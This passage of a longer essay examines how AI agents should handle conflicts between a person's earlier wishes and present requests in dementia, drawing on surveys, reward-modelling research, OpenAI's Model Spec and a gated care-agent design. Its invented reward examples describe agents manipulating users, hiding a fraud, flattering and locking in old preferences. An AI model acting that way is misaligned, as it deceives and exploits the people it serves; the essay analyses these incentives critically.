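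The respondents were whiter, better educated and less religious than older Americans generally. They worried about abuse but expressed complete trust in their relatives. Relatives commit most of the financial abuse of older people, so the respondents' preference for help from family is little evidence of how safe that help would be.

### A short film can change the answer

People's preferences about life with dementia may depend on what they picture. Volhard, Jessen and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Advance directives for future dementia can be modified by a brief video* with 278 healthy German women aged 19 to 89. The women rated how likely they would be to accept life-sustaining treatment in five emergencies, including pneumonia, a dangerous aneurysm and a coma after a stroke. Two-thirds imagined having advanced dementia, and the rest imagined being physically frail with a clear mind.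 Those who imagined dementia were less willing to accept treatment, though the difference was fairly small (about a third of a standard deviation).

The researchers then showed each woman in the dementia group one of two films, each six and a half minutes long and cut from the same documentary about one woman. One film showed what she could still do, and the other showed daily tasks she could no longer manage while her relatives described the abilities she had lost. The women who had seen the first film were more willing to accept treatment than those who had seen the second. The effect was clearest for quick, effective treatments such as antibiotics for pneumonia.

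Nobody in the experiment signed or rewrote a real directive, and the women gave their new ratings soon after watching, when a film's influence is probably strongest. The main comparison was between the two films, so the experiment doesn't show whether the hopeful one raised acceptance or the bleak one lowered it. Men might also respond differently.

Even so, the result gives agents reason to be careful about treating every signed instruction as an earlier settled wish. If a few scenes from a documentary can change a woman's preference, that preference may not have been very considered or lasting. This is less of a worry for someone like Hawkins's Rupina, because she would learn nothing new from a film of a contented patient.

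Volhard and colleagues think people writing directives should see more than the losses dementia brings. That seems right, but whoever chooses the scenes can steer the decision, and a cheerful film alone would be misleading. A lawyer or doctor could show both films, wait a few weeks, and ask whether the person still wants the same thing.

### Who should control an AI agent?

Researchers have also begun to ask whether people would trust software to represent them. Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025), in *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, showed storyboards of possible future AI agents to 16 healthy older adults and to nine pairs of a person with memory problems and the relative who looked after them. The scenes covered everyday tasks such as cooking, travel and managing money, and varied in how much the agent did on its own initiative.

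The healthy participants were reluctant to start using an AI agent because they worried that depending on it would make dementia more likely. But if their minds began to fail, they wanted immediate access to an agent that already knew them well. They can't easily have both. If Ruth starts using an agent only after her memory has gone, it won't have observed how she handled money for fifty years and will have to rely on what her relatives say.

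Participants with memory problems hoped an AI agent would make them less of a burden on their carers. They also thought an agent that really knew them could speak up for their needs when they were less able to. Both they and their carers had doubts about what role it should have and how much personal information it should see. Each participant with memory problems took part with the relative who cared for them, so they may have been reluctant to say they wanted protection from that relative.

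In the other study, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), 15 people in Singapore aged 41 to 68 trained a prototype AI agent to make resuscitation decisions for them. The agent, ACPAgent, was built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed. It made decisions in five situations, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives in disagreement. Participants agreed with 86.7% of the agent's decisions. By comparison, Sim and colleagues cite research in which human proxies got patients' wishes wrong about a third of the time.

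The comparison favors the AI agent, because the participants had just told it their preferences and may have been inclined to accept a reasonable answer. They were also lucid throughout, so their agreement shows that the agent could reproduce what they wanted that afternoon, but not how it should respond if one of them is impaired in twenty years and asks for something different.

Participants had quite different ideas about what the tool should do. Some saw it as a teaching aid that would help them think through the choices. Others wanted a legal tool to defend their wishes and reduce family conflict. Another idea was to let it act as a proxy, as long as a human approved its decisions.

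The last two roles are hard to combine. The AI agent can't defend Ruth's wishes against her son if he has to approve every decision. But if nobody has to approve the decisions, nobody can correct the agent when it misunderstands her or relies on a wish she gave up years ago. An independent person could approve decisions instead, but six of the 15 participants couldn't name anyone they trusted to act for them.

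Participants in the two studies also differed on whom the AI agent should be loyal to. The Singapore participants who wanted a defender had in mind wishes they had recorded while lucid. The people with memory problems in Chang and colleagues' study wanted help expressing their needs later, when they could no longer speak up for themselves. Both groups might call this an advocate, but if Ruth asks to leave her house to her carer, the first kind would defend her old will, while the second might call a lawyer for her.

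Sim and colleagues favour an AI advocate that learns a person's values over time, but say designers still need to work out who oversees it and when it should stop acting. They also cite evidence that people facing a possible loss may prefer to delegate to AI because it seems to have no selfish motives. That would give AI an advantage over a son who expects to inherit, but if the son chooses its settings and can switch it off, his interests may still affect what it does.

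### What can surveys settle?

Almost everyone in these studies was healthy. Toomey's survey excluded people diagnosed with dementia, everyone in the 2024 experiment was under 52, and the nine people with memory problems who saw the storyboards were in the early stages of decline. None of them could look back on the condition they were asked about, unlike the bipolar patients in the British survey on self-binding directives.

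A critic could therefore say that these surveys cover only one side of the conflict, the views of healthy people. Toomey accepts that his own survey leaves open whether anyone should override a person with dementia for the sake of who she used to be. If healthy people had all said they wanted to bind their later selves, a defender of present requests would still have good reason to be unconvinced.

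But most participants in the 2024 experiment let the later wish prevail, even over their own earlier one. They belonged to the group one would expect to side with the earlier self, so this result is more persuasive than the opposite one would have been. The result does not extend easily to money. None of these studies asked people what they would want if they later begged to send their savings to a stranger, and only 8% would keep sole control over large donations, which suggests that most would want some protection.

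A majority view also doesn't give anyone the authority to act for a particular person. If Ruth had been in the experiment, she might have been among the 41% who would uphold their own refusal of treatment. An agent can use a survey as a starting assumption when nothing else is available, but while Ruth still has capacity, it is much better to ask her. Kim and colleagues' question about leeway takes a minute to answer and would work just as well for money: "How much freedom should your daughter have to go against this?"

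Researchers could also ask people who already have dementia more questions. If Jaworska is right that many of them still value things, they can say what matters to them now, even if they can't follow a story about two conflicting treatment preferences. In the last stage they won't be able to answer, and an agent will have to judge from behaviour, such as whether Ruth opens her mouth for the spoon or turns away.

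## Which version of a person's preferences should an AI be built to serve?

A human agent can decide each of Ruth's requests as it comes. The developers of an AI agent often have to decide partly in advance whose preferences it will serve, because they train the software to earn a high score, and somebody's preferences have to determine that score. If Ruth at sixty and Ruth at eighty would score the same payment differently, the developers must choose one set of preferences or find a way to combine the two.

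*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem through the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI agent to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. Her first instruction is a self-binding directive. But nothing suggests that Alice has lost capacity, so the agent could reasonably remind her of what she said and then order the food.

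The second half of the story is more troubling. Suppose the developers trained the agent to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing people's worries about their health satisfies them more than encouraging them to eat well. It will then ignore her first instruction and reassure her until she eats badly without guilt. Alice ends up content and approves of what the agent did, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

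### A score that depends on the person's state of mind

Researchers often describe an AI agent's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes the situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and it aims to maximize its total reward. The rule that assigns rewards stays fixed, which amounts to assuming that the person the agent serves never changes her mind.

Carroll and colleagues let the rule depend on the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how she would judge an event, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can then change both the world and how she judges that action.

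In symbols, the model has a set *S* of situations, a set Θ of cognitive states, a set *A* of actions, a transition rule and a family of reward functions. When the situation is *s*, the person is in state θ and the agent takes action *a*, the transition rule gives the probability

*P*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*)

that the next situation will be *s*′ and her next state θ′. The reward *R*(θ, *x*) is the score she would give in state θ to a step *x*, which consists of a situation, an action and the situation that follows. The same step can have a different score for every θ. Because θ′ depends on *a*, the agent can sometimes earn more by changing the person than by doing what she wants.

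If the same policy, or rule for choosing actions, is best by every cognitive state's scores, the agent can follow it. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous, and someone has to decide which state's scores count.

### Whose scores count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI agent, five of which resemble positions in philosophy. In the table, *x*ₜ is the step at time *t*, θₜ is the person's state at that time, θ₀ is her state when the agent starts work, and θₙ is her state at the end. φ is a state the developers choose.

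| Objective | What the AI agent aims for | Nearest philosophical position |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The largest Σ *R*(θₜ, *x*ₜ) | Dresser: interests belong to the person who is here now |
| Initial reward | The largest Σ *R*(θ₀, *x*ₜ) | Dworkin: earlier decisions keep their authority |
| Final reward | The largest Σ *R*(θₙ, *x*ₜ) | Paul and Sunstein: what matters is the person's own judgment afterwards |
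| Privileged reward | The largest Σ *R*(φ, *x*ₜ) | Ideal observer theory: the right judgment is a fully informed and impartial one |
| Unambiguous desirability | A policy that every θ scores at least as high as inaction | Pettigrew: the person should approve both before and afterwards |

Real-time reward only roughly matches Dresser's view, and initial reward only roughly matches Dworkin's. Dresser cares about how the present Ruth fares and would object to a payment that ruins her, whereas real-time reward counts only how she scores the payment at the time. Dworkin thinks an earlier decision binds someone who can no longer direct her own life, but initial reward would hold a person to her starting preferences even while she can still revise them. In this respect it is closer to Parfit's "present-aim" theory, which Carroll and colleagues mention. Under that theory, a person should act on her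 present aims without giving special weight to her future ones.

The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend nudges that people later judge to have left them better off. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that a nudge might manipulate people into approving of it, and suggests that they should also approve beforehand. Unambiguous desirability extends his suggestion from single nudges to everything an AI agent does.

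Privileged reward covers many views, because the state φ need not be one that anyone has ever been in. One way to choose φ would be Carter's method of imagining that Margo could reflect on her preferences.

### An illustration with invented scores

Suppose Ruth started using an AI agent to make her payments while she was still careful with money. A man has since convinced her that he is from her bank, and she asks the agent to pay him.

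| | Pay | Don't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Ruth | −100 | 0 |
| Present Ruth | +10 | −5 |

An agent that maximises real-time reward pays, because the present Ruth prefers +10 to −5. An agent that maximises initial reward refuses, because the earlier Ruth prefers 0 to −100.

With final reward, the decision depends on whether Ruth ever sees through the fraud. If she never does, she will score the payment at +10, so the agent should pay. If she does, she will judge it as the earlier Ruth would, so the agent should refuse. Let *q* be the chance that she sees through it, whatever the agent does. The expected score is 10 − 110*q* for paying and −5 + 5*q* for refusing, so the agent pays if *q* is below about 13%.

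The result is worse if the agent can affect what she finds out. Refusing to pay the scammer and telling her the truth scores 0, but paying and keeping her deceived scores +10, so an agent that maximises final reward has a reason to help the scammer hide the fraud.

Privileged reward gives a sensible answer if the developers choose φ well. Carroll and colleagues suggest scoring everything as the person would if her beliefs were correct. If Ruth now knew that the caller was a thief, she would not want to pay him. As with Mill's unsafe bridge, this works because the request rests on a false belief. In the case of the house, developers would have to decide whether φ should resemble Ruth before her dementia or Ruth now, which is the original question.

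The unambiguous test blocks the payment, since the earlier Ruth scores it far below doing nothing. But suppose a standing order already pays the scammer every month, so that doing nothing lets the payments continue. The earlier Ruth would score cancelling the order 100 points higher than leaving it in place, but the present Ruth would score it 15 points lower, so the test blocks the cancellation too. Whenever the two disagree, the test keeps whatever arrangement existed when the agent arrived. If a scammer persuaded Ruth to set up the standing order a day before she installed the agent, the agent couldn't cancel it.

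The test also depends on which versions of Ruth it includes. Carroll and colleagues include only states that the person could actually reach. An undeceived Ruth is usually reachable, because somebody could explain the fraud to her. But if dementia had permanently altered her values before the agent started work, the earlier Ruth would not be reachable, and her preferences would not count against the new will. Carroll and colleagues note that developers could add unreachable states, which would make the test stricter.

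The other three objectives are designed to keep the agent from influencing the person, each in a different way. The first scores each moment by the state she would have been in without the agent. The second uses real-time reward but forbids the agent to alter how her states would have developed. The third, myopic reward, counts reward only one step ahead. With Ruth's scores, the agent pays the caller under all three, because he deceived her without the agent's help. Under the second, the agent couldn't even tell her the truth if that would change her mind.

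Carroll and colleagues would not welcome that last result, because they think a change of belief generally shouldn't count as a change in what someone values. But they point out that current methods for learning people's preferences mix the two.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either could lead an AI to influence people in unwanted ways or are too cautious to be practical. Their evidence is a set of small invented examples. These show that each objective fails somewhere, but not how often it would fail with real people or whether someone could devise a ninth that works. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to treat people whose preferences change.

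### When the AI agent causes the change

An AI agent could also change Ruth's mind, as the scammer did in the illustration. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an agent can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them and scores the first at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. An agent that maximises real-time reward over three or more steps will convert him.

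The same thing happens with Ruth's scores, but it takes longer. Suppose she is still sceptical of the caller, and the agent could win her over by making a first payment against her wishes. That payment scores −100 and each later one scores +10, whereas refusing every time scores 0. If the agent plans for twelve or more payments in total, winning her over scores higher than refusing.

Planning less far ahead would remove this incentive, but it can create others. A system that optimizes only for the next click, for example, is the most likely to show misleading headlines, because it doesn't account for the trust readers lose later. Carroll and colleagues find no planning horizon that reliably prevents unwanted influence.

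Real-time reward can even favour influence that no version of the person wants. In another of their examples, someone scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. After the influence, she scores them at 25 and 20. She prefers being left alone both before and after, but the agent earns more by keeping her influenced because all her scores are then higher.

They argue that common training methods already create similar incentives. Training a recommender system on clicks over time resembles using real-time reward. Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers after reading them. This resembles using final reward, and it can teach a chatbot to flatter the reader or hide information. The comparisons rest on strong simplifying assumptions, such as everyone's preferences changing in the same way. But researchers have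 documented the flattery in real chatbots, so the concern doesn't depend entirely on the theoretical model.

### Freezing a person in her old preferences

Under initial reward, the agent can't raise its score by changing Ruth's mind, but it may keep her from changing it herself. If she fell out with her son at seventy, in perfect health, and wanted to change her will, an agent still working from her preferences at sixty would resist. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie wants at the outset, when he approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may go on encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

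"Initial" also refers to when the agent starts, not to when the person is most capable. If the scammer convinced Ruth before she installed the software, her initial preferences already include paying him. The agent would keep paying even if she later saw through the fraud. Asking her again every few months might not help, because an agent that has kept her deceived will get the same answer.

Using initial reward also doesn't remove every incentive to change someone. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An agent that serves that ambition pushes him into poetry. He then hates being a poet, but the agent keeps him at it because the earlier Derek would have approved.

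Carroll and colleagues doubt that the scores contain enough information for a formula to distinguish good influence from bad. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once it does, she feels energetic and wants it to keep nudging her. Her scores, and the way they change, are identical to Bob's. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob, but any rule based only on the scores has to treat them alike.

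Ruth's scores could be the same if she instead asked the agent to help her leave the house to her carer. The earlier Ruth might score this at −100 because she meant the house for her children, while the present Ruth, who is fond of the carer, scores helping at +10 and refusing at −5. Real-time reward, initial reward and the unambiguous test would each treat the will as they treated the payment. But the agent needs to know why her scores changed, because there is a good reason to refuse the payment even for the present Ruth's sake, and there may be none to obstruct the will.

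### Better information, new values or noise?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes genuine changes of value from changes that come from learning or reflection. If someone's preferences change only because she learns more, an AI agent can aim for what she would want if she knew the facts and had thought about them. This approach suits the wire transfer. But when values themselves drift or are transformed, the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones, and more information won't show which to follow. If Ruth knows that her children visit every Sunday and still wants the carer to have the house, her request may come from a change in her values.

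Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that developers build general-purpose AI agents to meet the standards of a good assistant, rather than to satisfy a person's preferences. Society would have to work out and agree on those standards. They suggest such an assistant would admit uncertainty about what the person wants. When a choice is hard, it would help her decide without pretending to know the best answer. It would recognise that her values can take priority over an immediate request, and it would let those values change, even by drift, without manipulating or restricting her.

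This proposal is closer to how a decent human agent behaves than any of the eight totals. An agent built this way would tell Ruth about the fraud, for example, even if the news upset her. But the proposal gives conflicting advice about the house. An assistant that puts her values above her immediate request might protect the plan she made for her children, while one that lets her values drift might call the lawyer. The proposal does more to improve how the agent treats Ruth than to settle what it should do.

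Some apparent changes of mind reflect neither learning nor new values. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in features such as how many children depended on them and how long they had been waiting. Each session contained 60 choices, and six appeared twice in every session. The 404 people in the main analysis completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

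When asked the same question repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Models trained on each person's choices were least accurate for the least consistent people, and for many of them the predictions got worse over time.

Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied on fewer features of the patients in later sessions. These participants may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. An AI agent should probably ignore a change caused by tiredness and follow one that came from reflection, but both produce the same pattern of answers, so the researchers could not tell from the choices why people had changed. They recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices.

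The participants were laypeople making hypothetical decisions about strangers, so their answers may have been less stable than Ruth's views about her own house. But if ordinary survey participants often answer a hard question differently within two weeks, one surprising request from Ruth is weak evidence that her values have changed or that her dementia has progressed. An AI agent that pays her bills can easily bring up the request again next week and ask her why she wants it.

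### Limiting how an AI agent may change someone

If an AI agent will affect its principal's preferences whatever it does, developers could try to limit how it does so. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, take this approach. They criticise the unambiguous test because inaction always passes it, so that in practice it would often recommend doing nothing. They would have the agent promote the person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within five limits:

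- Her immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values should not come into serious conflict with one another.
- She should not reject what happened when she looks back at the end of the period.
- The agent should not shift her preferences too far or too fast, compared with a chosen baseline.
- Factual errors that shape her preferences should not grow.
- When the agent is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

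Their model also treats a person's beliefs and preferences separately. This is an improvement for cases like the wire transfer, because the agent can correct what Ruth believes about the caller without treating that as an attack on her values. The limit on factual errors rules out hiding the fraud from her. Keeping her options open is another reason not to send the money, and to prefer a new will to an immediate gift of the house.

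Developers need to choose the baseline carefully. Kanwal and Tran say it need not be inaction, and that for an educational system it might be a human tutor. For Ruth, developers might compare the AI agent with an honest human agent who has nothing to gain. If they used inaction as the baseline, the changes the scammer causes would become part of it, and the AI agent would have to limit how quickly it undid them.

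Two of the limits work badly in dementia. Kanwal and Tran use the person's preferences at the end of the period to judge whether she endorses what happened. For Ruth, that may be when she is most impaired and least able to remember what the agent did. Their formula for factual errors requires that the expected error in the person's beliefs never increase from one step to the next. Ruth's illness could make her beliefs less accurate however well the agent behaves, so the formula, read literally, might rule out every policy. Developers could fix this by counting only the errors the agent adds.

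Kanwal and Tran sketch a method but leave open how to measure preferences, how much influence is too much, and which baseline to use. Those choices will decide many hard cases, but stating them explicitly at least lets Ruth, her family or a regulator dispute them.

### The missing variable

None of these proposals models capacity. Carroll and colleagues' cognitive states can include confusion and false beliefs, but their model doesn't mark which states leave a person able to make a particular decision. Kanwal and Tran mention that bioethicists use capacity to separate autonomous preferences from those that coercion or illness produces, but their equations contain no term for it. The proposals therefore represent both an Alice who is tired of salad and a Ruth who can't understand what a wire transfer does only as people whose scores have changed.

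Developers could add a variable for whether the person, in state θ, has capacity to make decision *d*. When she has capacity and nobody is pressuring her, the agent would use her latest preferences. This rule would cover Alice's burger and the will Ruth makes at seventy after quarrelling with her son.

The agent could also affect Ruth's capacity to decide. It might help her understand a transfer by explaining it slowly in the morning, or confuse her with four screens of text at bedtime. If finding that she lacked capacity let the agent follow earlier preferences that were easier to satisfy, it would have an incentive to confuse her. So someone other than the agent should check its assessments of her capacity, at least for large sums.

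The agent could use a perfect measure of capacity to determine when Ruth's latest preferences stop being decisive, but not which scores to use after that. Dworkin and Dresser would choose different ones.

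## What do AI assistants do now, and what rules could they follow?

The published rules for AI assistants, like the formal models, don't address decision-making capacity. For example, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trains its models to follow instructions called the *Model Spec* (2025). The October 2025 version has rules for users who show signs of mania or delusion, but none for users who have dementia or have lost capacity, or for people acting under a power of attorney.

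OpenAI announced updates to its Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the first added principles for users under 18, and the second clarified, among other things, how assistants should handle false premises. Neither announcement included a change on lost capacity or on how assistants rank instructions. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as partly a target, so its models may not always follow it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how closely they do. Ruth's wire transfer would make a good test case.

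### What OpenAI's rules imply for Ruth's transfer

OpenAI ranks instructions by their source. Its own rules come first, then those of the developer who built the app, then the user's. Default guidelines come last, and a user can override them without mentioning them. If two instructions from the same level conflict, the later one overrides the earlier one.

Suppose Ruth set up an AI agent while she was still careful with money, and told it never to send more than $1,000 to someone new. Today she tells it to send $20,000 to the man on the phone. Both are user instructions, so the agent follows the new one, even if her memory has declined since she gave the first. The agent may also no longer have access to the old instruction. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software drops part of it and gives priority to the newest and most relevant material.

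Other rules would slow the payment down. OpenAI wants an assistant to agree with the user on a scope before it carries out a complex task, including what it may do and how much it may spend. If the scope includes Ruth's $1,000 limit, the assistant has to stop and ask her before exceeding it. When it asks her to confirm an irreversible step, it should also tell her who will receive the money and whether the recipient looks trustworthy. A good human agent would do this first, and it might be enough, as a bank teller's note was for Jane Isay.

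But Ruth is the user who agreed the scope, so she can widen it by saying yes. OpenAI lets an assistant push back when a request seems to conflict with the user's interests or long-term goals, but "once the user understands the concern", the assistant should respect her decision. One could read this condition as a small capacity test, since someone who can't understand the warning hasn't met it. But OpenAI doesn't explain what the assistant should do in that case, and it tells assistants not to become persistent or argumentative. If Ruth answers, "Yes, I understand, the bank explained it all to me," the agent may well make the payment.

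The agent also cannot ring Ruth's daughter on its own initiative, because OpenAI forbids an assistant to leave the agreed scope even when doing so seems to be in the user's best interest. In one of OpenAI's examples, an assistant may advise a user about a difficult colleague but must never itself message the colleague. The rule is reasonable, because few people would confide in software that might contact their relatives without being asked. But it means Ruth's agent can only offer a warning, unless she included "ring my daughter" in the scope beforehand.

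A model might still refuse to pay because the payment would help a criminal. OpenAI bars its models from facilitating illicit behaviour, but it wrote that rule mainly with dishonest users in mind, and Ruth is the victim.

Two of OpenAI's worked examples come closer to Ruth's situation. In one, a user who has gone two nights without sleep feels close to universal truths and asks for the cheapest flights to Iceland tomorrow. The approved reply suggests rest and a talk with a professional or someone the user trusts, and doesn't list any flights. The example belongs to a rule that users can't override, so OpenAI already allows signs of an impaired mind to outweigh a present request. The example doesn't show what the assistant should do if the user asks again the next day. A model trained on it might also fail to notice Ruth's impairment, because she sounds calm and has slept well.

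In the other example, a user wants help writing a resignation letter to hand in tomorrow. In the approved reply, the assistant first reminds them that they have been saving for a house and want a stable income. OpenAI counts writing the letter straight away as a mistake. So the assistant should mention the earlier wish but not let it override the request. That seems right for someone who can weigh the reminder, but Ruth may be unable to, or may forget it within the hour.

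### Trusted Contact

OpenAI lets users authorise one kind of contact in advance. In May 2026 it began offering Trusted Contact, an optional feature for adults (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). The user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring then detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious risk, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained people aims to review the case within an hour. If they agree that the risk is serious, ChatGPT sends the contact a short message.

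In OpenAI's sample message, the contact is told that the user discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern, and is asked to reach out. These messages contain no transcript.

The feature would do nothing about Ruth's transfer, because it covers only self-harm. It also doesn't bind her, since users can remove their contact at any time. That makes sense for a feature people have to volunteer for, and a person in despair who resents being watched might otherwise stop talking to ChatGPT. But it would be a serious weakness against fraud. Isay's caller told her not to ring the bank, and a caller like him could just as easily talk Ruth through deleting her daughter's name.

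Several parts of the feature would still suit payments. Ruth would choose the contact herself while well, be told before any message was sent, and keep the details private. Human review would catch some false alarms. A wire transfer takes less time than the hour needed for that review, so the agent would have to hold the money until the review was finished.

### A design for AI agents in dementia care

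*Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (Medda and Gong, 2026) proposes a system for following up everyday problems at home, such as a missed test result or a pill dispenser that has recorded no dose. A language model interprets what has happened and suggests a next step. Separate software with fixed rules then decides whether the system may take that step, so the model can't approve its own suggestions.

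Medda and Gong sort actions into five classes. The last column of the table adds comparable steps for Ruth's money, which their design does not cover.

| Class | What the AI agent may do | Example in care | Comparable step with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Observe and record | Log a routine event | Note a payment to someone new |
| A1 | Suggest or explain | Suggest a review of changed sleep | Tell Ruth the caller is probably a fraudster |
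| A2 | Take a reversible step authorised in advance | Give a reminder she agreed to | Hold a large payment for a day |
| A3 | Act only after a named person approves | Share a summary with a professional | Release the held payment |
| A4 | Never act alone | Diagnose, change medication, restrain her | Declare that she lacks capacity |

In simplified form, the rule-based software permits an action *a* only if

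*C*(*a*) × *R*(*a*) × *P*(*a*) × *Q*(*a*) = 1.

Each term is either 1 or 0. *C* is 1 if there is current consent for this purpose, *R* if the people involved have the right roles, *P* if the action's class allows it and any necessary approval exists, and *Q* if the information is good enough. A single 0 blocks the action. The risk must also fall within a range that the care provider has set for that action. The system then compares only the actions that pass these checks, weighing their benefit against harm, workload and uncertainty. Expected benefit therefore cannot make up for missing consent, whereas an AI agent that only maximised a total score, like those in the reward models, could trade one against the other.

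The software checks somebody else's record of the person's capacity instead of assessing capacity itself. Medda and Gong want that record to cover a particular decision at a particular time. A relative doesn't gain authority just by being available. A carer's report can create a task for someone to review, but it can't change what the system is allowed to do.

Medda and Gong tested their design on 18 situations they scripted themselves, using simulated tools. Their system handled all 18 correctly. A simple alarm that triggers a fixed action handled two, and a planner with no memory or permission checks handled one. When they removed only the permission software, their system handled 13 and attempted five actions it should not have taken. When they removed the check for outdated records, it accepted an old care plan and followed an old instruction about whom to contact.

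These results show that the parts work together as intended and the permission software matters, but they reveal little about how the system would perform in someone's home. Medda and Gong derived the situations from the same requirements as the design, and the two simple systems lacked the features that most of the situations test. Medda and Gong also fixed the suggested actions in advance, so the tests don't show whether a real language model would interpret events correctly. No patients took part, and none of the situations involved a payment or a will.

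In one test situation that resembles Ruth's conflict, the person has withdrawn consent for the system to contact a relative, and the system correctly stops contacting that relative. But the test doesn't check whether the person had capacity to withdraw consent, or who suggested it. If Ruth's carer persuaded her to cut off her children, the same rule would help the carer. The design reduces this risk by referring the problem to a professional service when the system can't contact the family.

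### Five rules and four requests

Developers could give an AI agent one of several rules for conflicts between a present request and an earlier wish. Ruth's three requests pose different problems for these rules. She wants to send $20,000 to the caller, see a lawyer about leaving her house to the carer, and add chicken to the grocery order.

A fourth request tests how the rules handle a sincere change of heart late in life. Ruth quarrelled with her brother Frank over their father's money thirty years ago. When she set up the AI agent, she told it never to pay him. Frank is now ill, and every week for three months she has asked the agent to send him $1,000. She remembers the quarrel and says she is tired of it. She can no longer manage her finances as a whole, and nobody has assessed whether she has capacity for this decision.

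| Rule | $20,000 to the caller | House to the carer | Chicken | $1,000 to Frank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the latest instruction | Pays after a warning | Books the lawyer | Orders it | Pays |
| Obey the earlier one | Refuses | Won't book the lawyer | Orders a vegetarian meal | Refuses |
| Follow the cause of the conflict | Corrects the belief and refuses | Depends on what she wants when the carer is out | Depends on whether she forgot her principle or gave it up | Pays, if the change seems to be her own |
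| Delay in proportion to irreversibility | Holds the payment for days | Books the lawyer, but would delay a gift of the house | Orders it | Pays after a day or two |
| Hand over to a person named in advance | Her daughter decides | Her daughter decides, though she expects to inherit | Her daughter decides, if anyone rings her about chicken | Her daughter decides, and may dislike Frank |

**Obey the latest instruction.** This rule is close to OpenAI's. An agent that follows it never has to judge whether Ruth has capacity, so it can't get that judgment wrong. If a product with 100 million users wrongly found that one in a thousand lacked capacity, it would overrule 100,000 capable people. The rule also works well when someone else will check the request later, as a careful lawyer would with the will. It fails when the AI agent is the last check, as with the wire transfer, where it gives control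 of Ruth's savings to whoever spoke to her most recently.

**Obey the earlier instruction.** This rule lets Ruth protect herself even if a scammer calls at three in the morning and the agent can't reach anyone for help. Knowing that, she may be willing to let an agent handle her money sooner. But the agent would refuse to pay Frank for as long as he lived. It would also hold Ruth to wishes she gave up while healthy but never deleted from the software. And if it refused to book the lawyer, it would keep her from the person best placed to find out whether she can still make a will.

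**Follow the cause of the conflict.** Of the five rules, only this one treats the caller and Frank differently because of Ruth's reasons. She wants to pay the caller because she believes a lie, and she wants to pay Frank because she has forgiven him. She would probably accept that distinction, before or after becoming ill. But the agent has to discover the cause, and the evidence is often ambiguous even to someone in the room with her. Even if the agent finds out that she wants chicken because dementia has weakened her attachment to vegetarianism, the rule doesn't tell it whether to order any.

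**Delay in proportion to irreversibility.** For this rule the agent mostly needs facts about the action, which are much easier to get than facts about Ruth. It can ask the bank whether a transfer can be reversed, and it knows that she could revoke a new will next month if she still had capacity. Developers would have to define irreversibility carefully, because even eating chicken can't be undone. The length of the delay should depend on how much Ruth would permanently lose if the request were a mistake.

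However, a delay has to end, and the agent must then pay or refuse. Some scammers can wait, as "Daniel" did for four months. Delay can also be irreversible, as with a will, because Frank may die during a long hold.

**Hand over to a person named in advance.** Ruth's daughter can visit, notice that the carer answers every question for her mother, and take her to a doctor. If she holds a durable power of attorney, she also has legal authority, which the software lacks. The greatest advantage is that Ruth chose her. But the rule fails if the person Ruth named is exploiting her, and it can't help people who have nobody to name, like some participants in the Singapore study. If the agent applied it to every request, Ruth would need her daughter's permission even for everyday things like meals.

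If the software hands the decision to the daughter, she still has to decide about the chicken. She may be no better than the software at choosing between her mother's past and present wishes, but she has more ways of finding out what her mother wants.

### What an AI agent can't easily tell

All but the first two rules depend on information an AI agent may not have, and even those two assume the agent knows whose instructions it is reading.

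Capacity would be hard to judge from conversation alone. Ruth's typing may be full of mistakes because she has lost her glasses. She may repeat a question because she is deaf in one ear, or struggle with a form that would defeat most people. The agent can learn more by asking her to explain in her own words what will happen to the money, though the caller may have coached her. OpenAI tells its models not to provide diagnoses in conversations about mental health. A similar limit would make sense here. The agent could report that Ruth asked the same question nine times and leave a person to judge her capacity.

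Recognising a scam is probably easier. *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (Kim, Gim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to detect scam conversations as they happen and warn people who have agreed to this. It draws on 185,300 cases, using material from the Korean National Police. Small language models trained on this material scored about 10% higher across a range of tasks than the average of two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini. The comparison didn't measure how many victims would heed a warning. But an agent that recognises the caller's script has good reason to hold the transfer, even if it hasn't assessed Ruth's mental capacity.

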